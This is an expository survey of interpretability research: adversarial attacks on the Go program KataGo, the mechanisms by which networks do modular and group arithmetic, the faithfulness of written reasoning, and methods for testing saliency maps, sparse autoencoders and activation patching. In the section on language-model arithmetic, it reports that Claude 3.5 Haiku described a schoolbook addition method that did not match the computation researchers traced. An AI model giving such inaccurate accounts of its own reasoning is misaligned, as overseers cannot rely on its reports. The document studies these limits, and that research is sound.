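| May 2023, trained on ring positions | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more such training | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, more such training | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, more such training | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final attacker from the training | 65,536 | 42% |

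The rows do not rank the defences fairly, because the attackers and search settings differ. More search generally made KataGo harder to beat, as did some of the training, but none of the defences solved the problem. In the "gift" attack, KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stopped it from recapturing.

Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer to test whether the architecture caused the weakness, but ring attacks still beat it. The researchers suspect self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only against copies of itself may never encounter the positions that expose its mistake. The new rings looked much like the old ones to people and were no harder to defend against, but KataGo failed to generalise from one to the next. Amateurs easily learn to recognise ring-shaped groups,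 so this is a case of H − M, knowledge that people have and the machine lacks.

KataGo therefore judges whether a group is safe by a shortcut, which failed when an opponent changed the conditions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and their experiments did not cover chess. However, they cite work by Timbers and colleagues, who beat a replica of AlphaZero at Go in 65% of games while it searched 800 positions per move. AlphaZero's training method offers no general protection against such mistakes.

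A consistent mistake could pass both of Schut and colleagues' filters for chess concepts. The teachability test rewards agreement with AlphaZero's moves, and an earlier version of AlphaZero can learn to copy a bad habit as well as a good one. The novelty test favours whatever is typical of AlphaZero's games and rare in human ones, which could include AlphaZero's peculiar errors. AlphaZero's results make it likely that most of its unusual plans are good, but they are evidence about its play as a whole. To check a particular concept, researchers could take its puzzle positions, have a different strong engine play on from both AlphaZero's move and the grandmaster's, and compare the results. They could also train an opponent to steer games towards positions where AlphaZero relies on the concept. If AlphaZero's moves kept winning under those conditions, the concept would have much better support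 than a high rating alone provides.

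## Unfamiliar methods of calculation inside networks

Researchers can test whether one of AlphaZero's moves was good, but nobody can write out the calculation that produced it. They have come much closer to doing this for small networks trained on arithmetic. In the best-known case, internal patterns that looked arbitrary turned out to be a method of addition that anyone who knows some trigonometry can follow.

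In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to do *modular addition*. In this kind of addition, the total starts again from 0 on reaching a fixed number called the modulus, as on a clock. With a modulus of 7, 5 + 4 gives 2. They used a modulus of 113 and trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorized those pairs but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the others right too, so it must have found a general method.

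Looking at which numbers a unit responds to would probably not have revealed the method. The activations of many units rise and fall in waves as the input increases. A wave that repeats 42 times between 0 and 113 and peaks at 0 is highest at the whole numbers 0, 35, 43, 70 and 78, which have nothing obvious in common.

### Adding angles

For a modulus P and a frequency k, the network turns each number a into the angle 2πka/P and stores the angle's cosine and sine. According to Nanda and colleagues, it then combines the two inputs with identities from school trigonometry:

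cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The network gives every possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/P), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. It adds these scores over several frequencies k and picks the answer with the highest total.

With a modulus of 7 and k = 1, the numbers 0 to 6 lie around a circle about 51.4° apart. The angle for 5 is 257.1° and the angle for 4 is 205.7°. They add up to 462.9°, which is one full turn plus 102.9°, the angle for 2. The score for each answer is cos(2πk(9 − c)/7):

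| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to find the answer, but the nearest wrong answers score 0.62, so a little noise could change the result. With three frequencies, the right answer scores 3 and every wrong answer scores −0.5.

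The network with a modulus of 113 relied on five of the 56 possible frequencies. A sum of cosines of the predicted form explained 95% of the variation in its scores, and 433 of the 512 units in its middle layer each mostly followed a single frequency. These patterns could still have been a by-product, so Nanda and colleagues also ran *ablations*, deleting parts of the calculation and measuring the network's error. They tested the ten directions in the middle layer's activations that carry the sine and cosine for each of the five frequencies.

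| Change to the network | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten directions | 0.00000012 |
| Delete the ten directions | 5.27 |

Giving each of the 113 answers equal probability would produce an error of 4.73. The network therefore needed these waves, and it did slightly better without everything else.

Later work found similar structure in other models. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image generator trained to add numbers shown as pictures uses the same identities. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) studied models that do modular arithmetic in several languages. Keeping only the average and five wave components of a layer's activations preserved the models' performance, and the models could not do the task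 without those components.

### Two methods or one

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named this method the Clock and described a second one. The Clock has to multiply values from one input by values from the other, which a transformer's attention can do. When the researchers fixed the attention to always weight both inputs equally, the network still learned to add.

It did so by averaging the two points on the circle. The midpoint lies somewhere inside the circle, like a topping on a pizza, and the line from the centre through it depends only on a + b. But the midpoint is close to the centre if the two numbers are nearly opposite each other, which makes the line hard to identify. The Pizza's score therefore has an extra factor:

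|cos(πk(a − b)/P)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/P)

With a modulus of 7, 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 both give 2. At frequency k = 1, the Clock scores the right answer at 1 in both cases. The Pizza scores it at 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 6 + 3, where the nearest wrong answers get 0.14. Other frequencies can make up for this low score because they arrange the numbers differently around the circle. At k = 2, the Pizza scores the right answer for 6 + 3 at 0.90.

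When Zhong and colleagues restricted the fixed-attention network to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores, and the Clock formula explained 75%. Someone who had tested only the Clock might have attributed the remaining 25% to noise. Both methods use the same waves, so deleting a frequency would damage either one, and researchers can't use that kind of ablation to tell them apart. Zhong and colleagues also found that, of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly, only 34% arranged the numbers in circles. They left the other methods for future work.

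Two later papers argue that the Clock and the Pizza are the same method. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) analyzed a supposed Clock network and a supposed Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They grouped the units by frequency and examined the units' inputs. In both networks, over 99% of the variation in a group lay in a flat disc, the shape produced by adding the two points rather than their angles. After training hundreds more networks, they concluded that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

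If they are right, Nanda and colleagues correctly identified the waves and the final scores but not the step that combines the two inputs. Zhong and colleagues' two networks did differ, though, since the score for the right answer depended much more on a − b in one than in the other. The dispute is partly about how different two calculations must be to count as separate methods. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) gives a more abstract description that fits both the Clock and the Pizza. In this description, each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and only one candidate is in every set.

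### Rival explanations of group multiplication

A harder task led to a longer dispute. The network receives two of the 120 possible shuffles of five objects and has to name the single shuffle that has the same result as doing one after the other. Such a shuffle always exists. Mathematicians call a set of operations that combine in this way a *group*, and modular addition is another example.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network represents each shuffle as a matrix (a grid of numbers) and multiplies the two matrices. Mathematicians have long known how to choose matrices whose products match the combined shuffles. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, so the Clock is a special case. Two patterns predicted by this theory explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's 120 scores, and keeping only those patterns reduced the error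 by 70%.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues trained the same kind of network on the same task and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in a trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. They found that nearly every unit sorts shuffles into sets called *cosets*, such as the set of all shuffles that send a particular object to a particular place.

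Suppose a unit checks whether the object in place 5 ends up in place 1. The first shuffle moves that object to some place p, and the second moves whatever is in place q to place 1. The object ends up in place 1 only if p and q are the same. The unit receives −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 for p = 1 to 5, and 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 for q = 1 to 5. If p and q are both 2, the values cancel and the unit stays off. If p is 4 and q is 2, the values are 2 and 2, which add up to 4, and the unit lowers the scores of all shuffles that would put the object in place 1. Twenty-five such checks are enough to identify any shuffle.

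If p is 1 and q is 2, the total is −2. The ReLU turns this into zero, so the unit wrongly stays off and the network needs another unit with the signs reversed. Stander and colleagues therefore predicted that replacing the ReLU with the absolute value would help. Accuracy stayed at 100% and the error fell sharply, although the network had never trained with the absolute value. Flipping the sign of both inputs did no harm, but flipping only one reduced accuracy to zero. They also showed that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits the coset account.

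In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated these interventions on a network that could not be using the coset method as described, and got results in the same direction. The interventions had tested features shared by more than one explanation.

Wu and colleagues used a stricter test, based on the idea that anyone who understands how a network works should be able to prove, without trying every input, that it gets most answers right. They turned each explanation into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy, and ran the programs on 100 trained networks. The coset explanation guaranteed 0% accuracy for every network, while their own guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of them, in about a third of the time needed to check every input.

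Their account combines the earlier two. Chughtai and colleagues' matrices move a small set of points onto one another, and each unit corresponds to a pair of those points. The most common matrices move five points, so covering every pair takes 25 units. This explains why networks learned one set of four-by-four matrices much more often than another of the same size, a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The less common set moves ten points and so needs 100 units.

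The proofs are strong evidence for the networks they cover. However, Wu and colleagues' program gave a guarantee of 0% for about half the networks, and in many of these they found units that didn't fit their account. A 0% guarantee is only weak evidence against the coset account, because the program's assumptions about whatever the account left open may have been needlessly pessimistic. Both earlier teams had described individual units correctly, but their explanations of how the units work together were wrong or incomplete.

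Later mathematical work supports part of this picture. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that under idealized training each unit in a two-layer network almost certainly settles on a single type of matrix. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) shows that simple networks learn these types one after another, in an order that depends on how the inputs are encoded.

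### Addition in large language models

Language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, and researchers disagree about how the models calculate. In 2025 Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that the models use trigonometry. In GPT-J and two other openly available models, they found numbers arranged along a helix, which combines a straight line for a number's size with circles for patterns that repeat every 10 or 100 numbers, for example. They argued that the models add using a version of the Clock. A year earlier, Nikankin and colleagues had studied several models, including GPT-J, and described a "bag of heuristics". In their account, many units each recognise a simple pattern, such as an answer within a certain range, and raise the scores of the answers that fit.

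Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features computed a rough sum, near 92, while another computed the final digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Combined, they gave 95. Similar features for final digits appeared in Claude Opus 4.6 in the rigged code tool case.

These accounts are easier to reconcile than their names suggest. A unit that responds whenever the answer ends in 5 can be described on its own as a heuristic, but its activity repeats every 10 numbers, so it can also be part of a wave. Finding the final digit of a sum is modular addition with a modulus of 10. The accounts do disagree about how general the method is. A Clock should work about equally well for any two numbers that the model represents accurately, whereas a bag of heuristics should fail wherever too few rules apply. The dispute over small networks also matters here, because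 circles in a language model's activations don't show that it adds angles.

The method may also depend on how the tokenizer splits numbers. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained models on addition from scratch. When an answer took up several tokens, the model had to compute each token as a sum modulo 1,000, and circular representations appeared. When the answer was a single token, several methods were possible, and the representation that emerged depended on the training algorithm.

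*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about concepts that repeat in a cycle. The circle for the days of the week may therefore store the days without performing the addition, even though it influences Llama 3 8B's answers.

When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This plausible explanation did not match the calculation the researchers had traced. The model presumably learned to explain addition from text written by people, and learned to do addition separately.

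### Misreading a model's written steps

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text could be more faithful than an explanation given afterwards, because it becomes input for what the model writes next. Researchers disagree about how far it reflects the model's calculation. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) cites work by Weiyan Shi and colleagues, who found that 30% to 60% of the steps written by several open models had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics questions. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that the company's model reasons as a human would, and dismissed some earlier critical results as due to a quirk of older models.

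Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which steps in a model's written reasoning depend on which earlier steps. They used solutions to 15 school mathematics problems by two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. They deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence, with no randomness in its choice of words. If the new sentence had a clearly different meaning, the later step depended on the deleted one. Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions each. Each question offered four earlier sentences, only one of which affected the later step, and showed how the later step would begin if that sentence were deleted.

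The participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Nobody scored above 48%, and neither a scientific background nor experience with AI made a significant difference. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants agreed, their shared answer was right 40% of the time (the paper's abstract gives 42%), which is hard to distinguish from luck with so few questions.

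In one of the test's questions, a man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the later step is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The obvious choice is the earlier sentence that gives this distance, but the correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that remark, the model began to plan what to work out first. Deleting the sentence with the distance lost no information, because the distance was also in the original problem. The test can therefore count a sentence as having no influence even though the model uses its information, and can count a remark with no mathematical content as crucial because it affects what the model writes next.

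The low scores are good evidence that people cannot predict what deleting a sentence will do, but weaker evidence that the models calculate in an unfamiliar way, because the test did not examine the calculation. Redundant sentences may also explain why participants were right 37.8% of the time for DeepSeek-R1 but only 20.9% for Qwen3. Participants who kept choosing sentences that stated relevant facts would do worse than chance if those facts also appeared elsewhere.

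## Checking the tool on networks whose answer is known

People misjudge even reasoning written in plain English, and they usually have no right answer to check a heatmap or an internal feature against. Researchers therefore also test their tools on networks where they know what the tool should find. In a *null test*, the network has learned nothing relevant, so nothing the tool reports can come from learning. In a *positive control*, researchers build or train a network to work in a particular way and check whether the tool recovers that mechanism.

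### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied the null test to the main heatmap methods. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random values one layer at a time, starting from the output, and recomputed the heatmaps after each step. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network could only guess on new images, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a normally trained one.

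Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed. It computes a gradient but zeroes negative values at every ReLU unit on the way back to the pixels. Its crisp pictures stayed almost the same however many layers were random, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model.

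Adebayo and colleagues used a very small network to show how the architecture can produce these outlines. It had one random 3 × 3 kernel, followed by ReLU units and a sum. The gradient at a pixel depends only on the kernel and on which nearby units are on. In a uniform patch of sky, these units are all in the same state, so the gradient is the same throughout. At the edge of a bird, some units switch on or off, and the gradient changes.

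Whether integrated gradients passed the test depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. With a black baseline, this method always gives black pixels a score of zero. Suppose an image has three white pixels and three black ones. If the white pixels score 3, 2 and 1 before randomisation and 1, 2 and 3 afterwards, their order has reversed, but the rank correlation across all six pixels is still 0.74, because it mostly reflects where the white pixels are. Randomising the weights also scrambles the signs of the scores. When the researchers kept the signs, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Software that plots only absolute values hides this change.

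Later work suggests that the failures come from altering the backward pass. Adebayo (2020) reported in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* that methods that modify backpropagation are insensitive to a network's higher layers. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tried that leaves the gradients unmodified responds to randomisation. RectGrad and DAVE both change the backward pass, so running this test matters more for them than for plain gradients.

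### Disputes about similarity

To run the test, researchers need a measure of how similar two maps are. A common choice is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two images. One factor in its formula is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, pointed out that random noise has a covariance of about zero with anything, which makes this factor tiny. A tool that ignored the network and printed fresh noise every time would therefore pass with an excellent score. Raw gradient maps are speckled, so they may owe some of their success to the speckle.

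Binder and colleagues also argued that an accurate map should stay partly the same when the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the output can't depend on it, whatever the weights above them, so a faithful map leaves the lake blank before and after randomisation. This is a good reason not to rank methods by how much their maps change, but it doesn't explain why guided backpropagation gave nearly the same pictures after every layer was randomised.

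In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) blamed the choice of images. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so the correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and a random network has nothing else to respond to. They instead combined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first of two groups. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients highlighted the espresso when applied to the trained network, and both objects when applied to a random network.

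The evidence is mainly example maps, but it is enough to show that guided backpropagation does depend on the model in some tasks, so the 2018 conclusion was too general. A map that stays the same after randomisation could still be correct, but it isn't evidence that the network learned anything. This limit applies to maps of ordinary photographs of a single animal.

### Dictionaries for untrained language models

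In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the null test on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They used the open Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they trained SAEs on the finished model and on versions with random weights, then had another language model label a sample of latents. To score a label, they gave that model passages with some tokens marked and had it use the label to judge whether the marks were in the right places.

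For the largest model, labels for the random networks scored about as well as labels for the trained one. The gap was wider for small models. A high average score therefore does not show that an SAE has found anything the model learned.

One of their controls rules out the simplest explanation, that the labelling process finds patterns in anything. They fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so a word no longer had a consistent representation. The labels then did little better than guessing, so the patterns in the random networks must have depended on the text.

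Multiplication by random weights can preserve such patterns. If a layer's activations are a sum of features, h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, and W is the next layer's matrix of random weights, then

Wh = f₁(Ww₁) + f₂(Ww₂) + …

Every feature gets a new direction but keeps its strength, so an SAE may still find it. Real layers also contain ReLUs or similar units, which complicates this. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random networks with ReLUs seemed to preserve such structure and could also make data look sparser, even when the input was pure noise. They left open which effect matters more in language models.

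A latent found in a random network may thus correctly track a property of the text, or result from the architecture, rather than being an artifact of the SAE. Most such latents were simple and tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas latents in the trained model's later layers responded to a wider range. A label such as "the word *because*" could be accurate for both networks. The trained network might even rely on that latent, since it can use structure it didn't have to learn.

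Researchers can also randomise part of the tool. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), partly random dictionaries earned nearly the same scores as trained ones, both for their labels and on a test of editing a model's behaviour through its latents (0.73 against 0.72 on the editing test). However, the partly random dictionaries could still learn a good deal. In one version, each entry had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, so training could determine up to 36% of its squared length.

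### A significance test against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, in which a randomised BERT appeared to detect whether film reviews were positive, proposes a statistical remedy. Researchers usually compare a probe's accuracy with guessing. The paper compares it with the accuracy of the same kind of probe on many randomised copies of the network. If there are B copies, the p-value is

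p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1)

If the trained network beats all 20 copies, the p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If one copy does as well as the trained network, the p-value is 2/21, or 0.095, and the result is not significant.

When the researchers applied this test to sentiment in the trained BERT, every layer did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random copies. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, the middle layers passed. The test can remove doubtful findings without removing everything. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, because a single random copy that scores well by chance is enough to block a finding, and the later layers were starting to outscore the copies.

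Twenty random copies are too few for a wide search. Testing each of BERT's 12 layers separately, without correcting for the number of tests, repeats the mistake in the original salmon study on a small scale. A standard correction would require a p-value below about 0.004 for each layer, which takes at least 239 random copies.

The choice of what to randomise also matters. In a third experiment, a probe read the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model. The random copies kept the trained embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token as it enters the model), which already contained some geographic information. Comparing the trained model with these copies therefore showed whether the later layers had added any, and the final ones had.

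The paper calls this test "a very low bar" because, it argues, the deeper problem is that many explanations can fit the same network. If two routes through a network are each enough to produce the answer, an explanation that names only the first fits as well as one that names only the second. The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would specify which questions it must answer, what forms it may take and how to measure its errors, and then report the range of explanations that fit about equally well. This would be very useful for strange results, because a baffling explanation deserves less weight if a familiar one fits just as well. So far it is a proposal, and the experiments cover only the significance test.

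### Shortcuts planted in image classifiers

Passing a null test shows that a tool responds to what the network learned, but not that it responds correctly. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used positive controls to check whether tools respond correctly. They trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. In the training images for a single class, they planted one of three shortcuts: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a slight blur of the background.

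They confirmed each shortcut by adding it to images that the network had placed in other classes. If more than 85% moved to the planted class, they counted the network as relying on the shortcut. They counted a network as normal if fewer than 10% moved for every shortcut. They then used SSIM, where 1 is a perfect match, to compare each heatmap with an ideal map that highlights only the tag.

| Method | Hand X-rays, network uses tag | Hand X-rays, normal network | Dogs, network uses tag | Dogs, normal network |
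|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlighted the tag whether or not the network used it. On the dog photographs, plain gradients matched the tag slightly better for the normal network than for the one that used the tag. Some of these false alarms may be accurate in a narrow sense, because a tag can slightly affect a score without changing the label. A user who sees the tag highlighted would still wrongly conclude that the network relies on it to choose the label.

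The methods did worse with the blur, even when the researchers knew to look for it. A user who doesn't suspect a shortcut has a further problem, because a heatmap of an image without the tag can't highlight the tag. On untagged hand X-rays, the maps from the two kinds of network were only weakly similar for three of the four methods. The shortcut may therefore have affected the maps even without the tag, but a user with only one network couldn't make that comparison.

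Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, and warned only some of them about possible shortcuts. No kind of explanation led unwarned participants to reject the flawed classifiers. Warned participants rejected them only when the shortcut was visible and they used TCAV, a tool that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user supplies.

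However, rejection is a demanding standard. Among people who received no warning, the median rating with SmoothGrad was 4 for normal classifiers and 3 for flawed ones, while people who saw only predictions gave both a 4, so the heatmaps seem to have raised some doubt. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may help detect unknown shortcuts.

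This partly explains why heatmaps worked so well on the wolf classifier. Snow is easy to see, and many of the students had named it before they saw any explanation. A tool can be useful for confirming what people already suspect even if it can't lead them to suspect something new.

### Known features and circuits

Researchers can test SAEs on artificial activations made from features they have chosen. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and added up about 20 of them for each example. They trained four SAE designs on these examples, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

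When all the features were equally common, a design called TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features, and one found only 3. In a more realistic version, the features' frequencies ranged from about 1 example in 16 to 1 in 316,000. All four designs then explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. A feature that people have never noticed may well be rare, so this result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to find unfamiliar concepts this way.

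Other benchmarks plant a *circuit*, the set of components and connections that carries out a task. Researchers can compile a short program into a transformer's weights, but such weights look little like those produced by ordinary training. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model to contain a known circuit. The model's task was to complete sentences in which one person gives something to another by supplying the recipient's name. Each method ranked the model's connections by importance, and its score was the probability that a connection in the circuit ranked above one outside it. Guessing would score 0.5 on average.

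| Method | Recovery score |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching, integrated gradients on activations | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching, average activations as replacements | 0.78 |
| Learned mask over connections | 0.74 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 |
| Exact activation patching | 0.28 |

Exact activation patching replaces the signal on one connection with its value from a different sentence and measures the effect on the answer. The attribution methods only approximate this, yet they did much better. Reversing the exact method's ranking would give a score of 0.72, so its errors were systematic. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples, and that testing connections one at a time can wrongly predict the effect of changing several together. On GPT-2 small, which has no planted circuit, exact patching was narrowly the best at finding circuits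 that reproduce the model's behaviour, so a method can do well on that measure and still fail to recover the planted circuit in another model.

That distinction affects how to interpret later progress. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports gains from combining methods and from filtering out components with unstable effects, but it scored circuits by how well they reproduced behaviour. The recovery scores also come from only one model and one task, and even the random ranking's score differed from the expected 0.5 by 0.06, so small differences between methods mean little.

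### Mechanisms nobody thought to plant

Researchers can plant only what someone has thought of. A hospital tag and a rule for choosing between two names are easy to describe, and methods designed by people may be better at finding such things than at finding what training produces on its own. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a tool would detect an alien concept. Low scores are more informative, because a tool that misses a rare feature of exactly the form it was built to find is unlikely to do better with a form nobody has considered.

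The planted patterns don't have to be meaningful to people. Korznikov and colleagues' random directions had no meaning, but they added together a few at a time, as SAE designers assume real features do. If a model stores information in some other way, this test can't show how an SAE would misreport it.

Ilyas and colleagues' relabelled photographs, such as cats labelled "deer", could provide a harder control, because a network trained on them relies on something other than the visible animal. If a heatmap tool showed a neat outline of the cat as the reason for the answer "deer", it would probably be wrong. The control would test whether a tool can report an invisible pattern without replacing it with a familiar one, though researchers would still have chosen the pattern's label and known it was there.

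## Checking whether the model uses what the tool reports

A tool that does well on planted shortcuts and circuits can still be wrong about a particular model, so researchers need to test a strange result on the model it came from. They can intervene on the reported feature, use it to predict the model's behaviour on new inputs, give it to another learner, or look for it again with independent tools and in separately trained models. Artifacts sometimes pass these tests too, and the more often they do, the weaker the evidence a pass provides.

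### How much a pass is worth

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a one in five chance that a strange feature is real, meaning that the model uses it as the tool reports. The odds are 1 to 4. If the feature then passes a test,

new odds = old odds × (chance that a real feature passes) / (chance that an artifact passes)

If real features pass 90% of the time and artifacts pass 30% of the time, a pass triples the odds to 3 to 4, a probability of 43%. If artifacts also pass 90% of the time, a pass does not change the odds. The table assumes throughout that real features pass 90% of the time.

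| Artifacts that pass | A pass multiplies the odds by | Probability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 69% | 3% |
| 30% | 3 | 43% | 3% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 27% | 6% |
| 90% | 1 | 20% | 20% |

Papers usually report how well their own feature did on a test. To find out how often artifacts pass, researchers have to run the same test on features they know are fake, such as random directions or the output of a null test. They also need to count their attempts, because someone who tests 100 artifacts when 30% pass will have 30 impressive demonstrations to choose from.

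A feature that the model uses can still be a bad one. The wolf classifier used snow, so its snow feature would pass this check.

### Interventions that open a dormant pathway

Intervening is the most direct test. Inside a network, researchers often use activation patching, which inserts activations from one input while the model processes another. If a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Paris" after receiving activations from "The Eiffel Tower is in", those activations seem to carry the location. *Subspace patching* replaces only the part of the activations that lies along a chosen direction v, of length 1. If a and a′ are the activations for the two inputs, the patched activations are

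a + (v·a′ − v·a)v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can produce the expected answer by a route the model never normally uses. They call this an *interpretability illusion*. Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the units hold x, 0 and x, and their output weights are 0, 2 and 1, so the output is x. The third unit carries the signal. The first is disconnected because its output weight is 0. The second is dormant, meaning that it is 0 for every input but would affect the output if changed.

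Let the original input be 1 and the other input 5. Patching the third unit changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5. Patching along the direction halfway between the first two units gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1, which is also 5. This second patch uses the difference between the inputs in the first unit, which is disconnected from the output, to change the second unit, which is normally dormant. Someone who looked only at the output would think both patches had found the signal.

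Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small, on sentences that mention two people and stop just before the name of the one who receives something. They looked for a direction that represents which name came first, using distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until patching along it has the desired effect. They searched a feed-forward layer, where 3,072 activations feed into only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions are disconnected. They also searched the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to.

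| What they patched | Reduction in the right name's lead | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layer, trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, trained direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

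Without its disconnected part, the feed-forward direction lost most of its effect, but the residual stream direction did not. Patching the whole feed-forward layer slightly favored the right name. Most tellingly, when the researchers replaced the feed-forward layer's weights with random matrices as a null test, they still found a direction there, and its effect was even stronger.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), whose group developed DAS, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard such directions as discoveries about how networks spread information over many units. They also argued that removing the disconnected part is a bad test, because even the third unit in the three-unit network fails it. By their calculation, the output after the patch drops from 5 to 1.8.

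That figure depends on Wu and colleagues not rescaling the remaining part of the direction to length 1. They state that rescaling would make the drop larger, but in this network it restores the output to the full 5. It does the same for the supposedly illusory direction, which gives 2.6 without rescaling. The test therefore can't separate the two directions in this network with or without rescaling, which supports Wu and colleagues' broader point. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in the example, since describing the hidden units in rotated coordinates swaps the two directions' roles.

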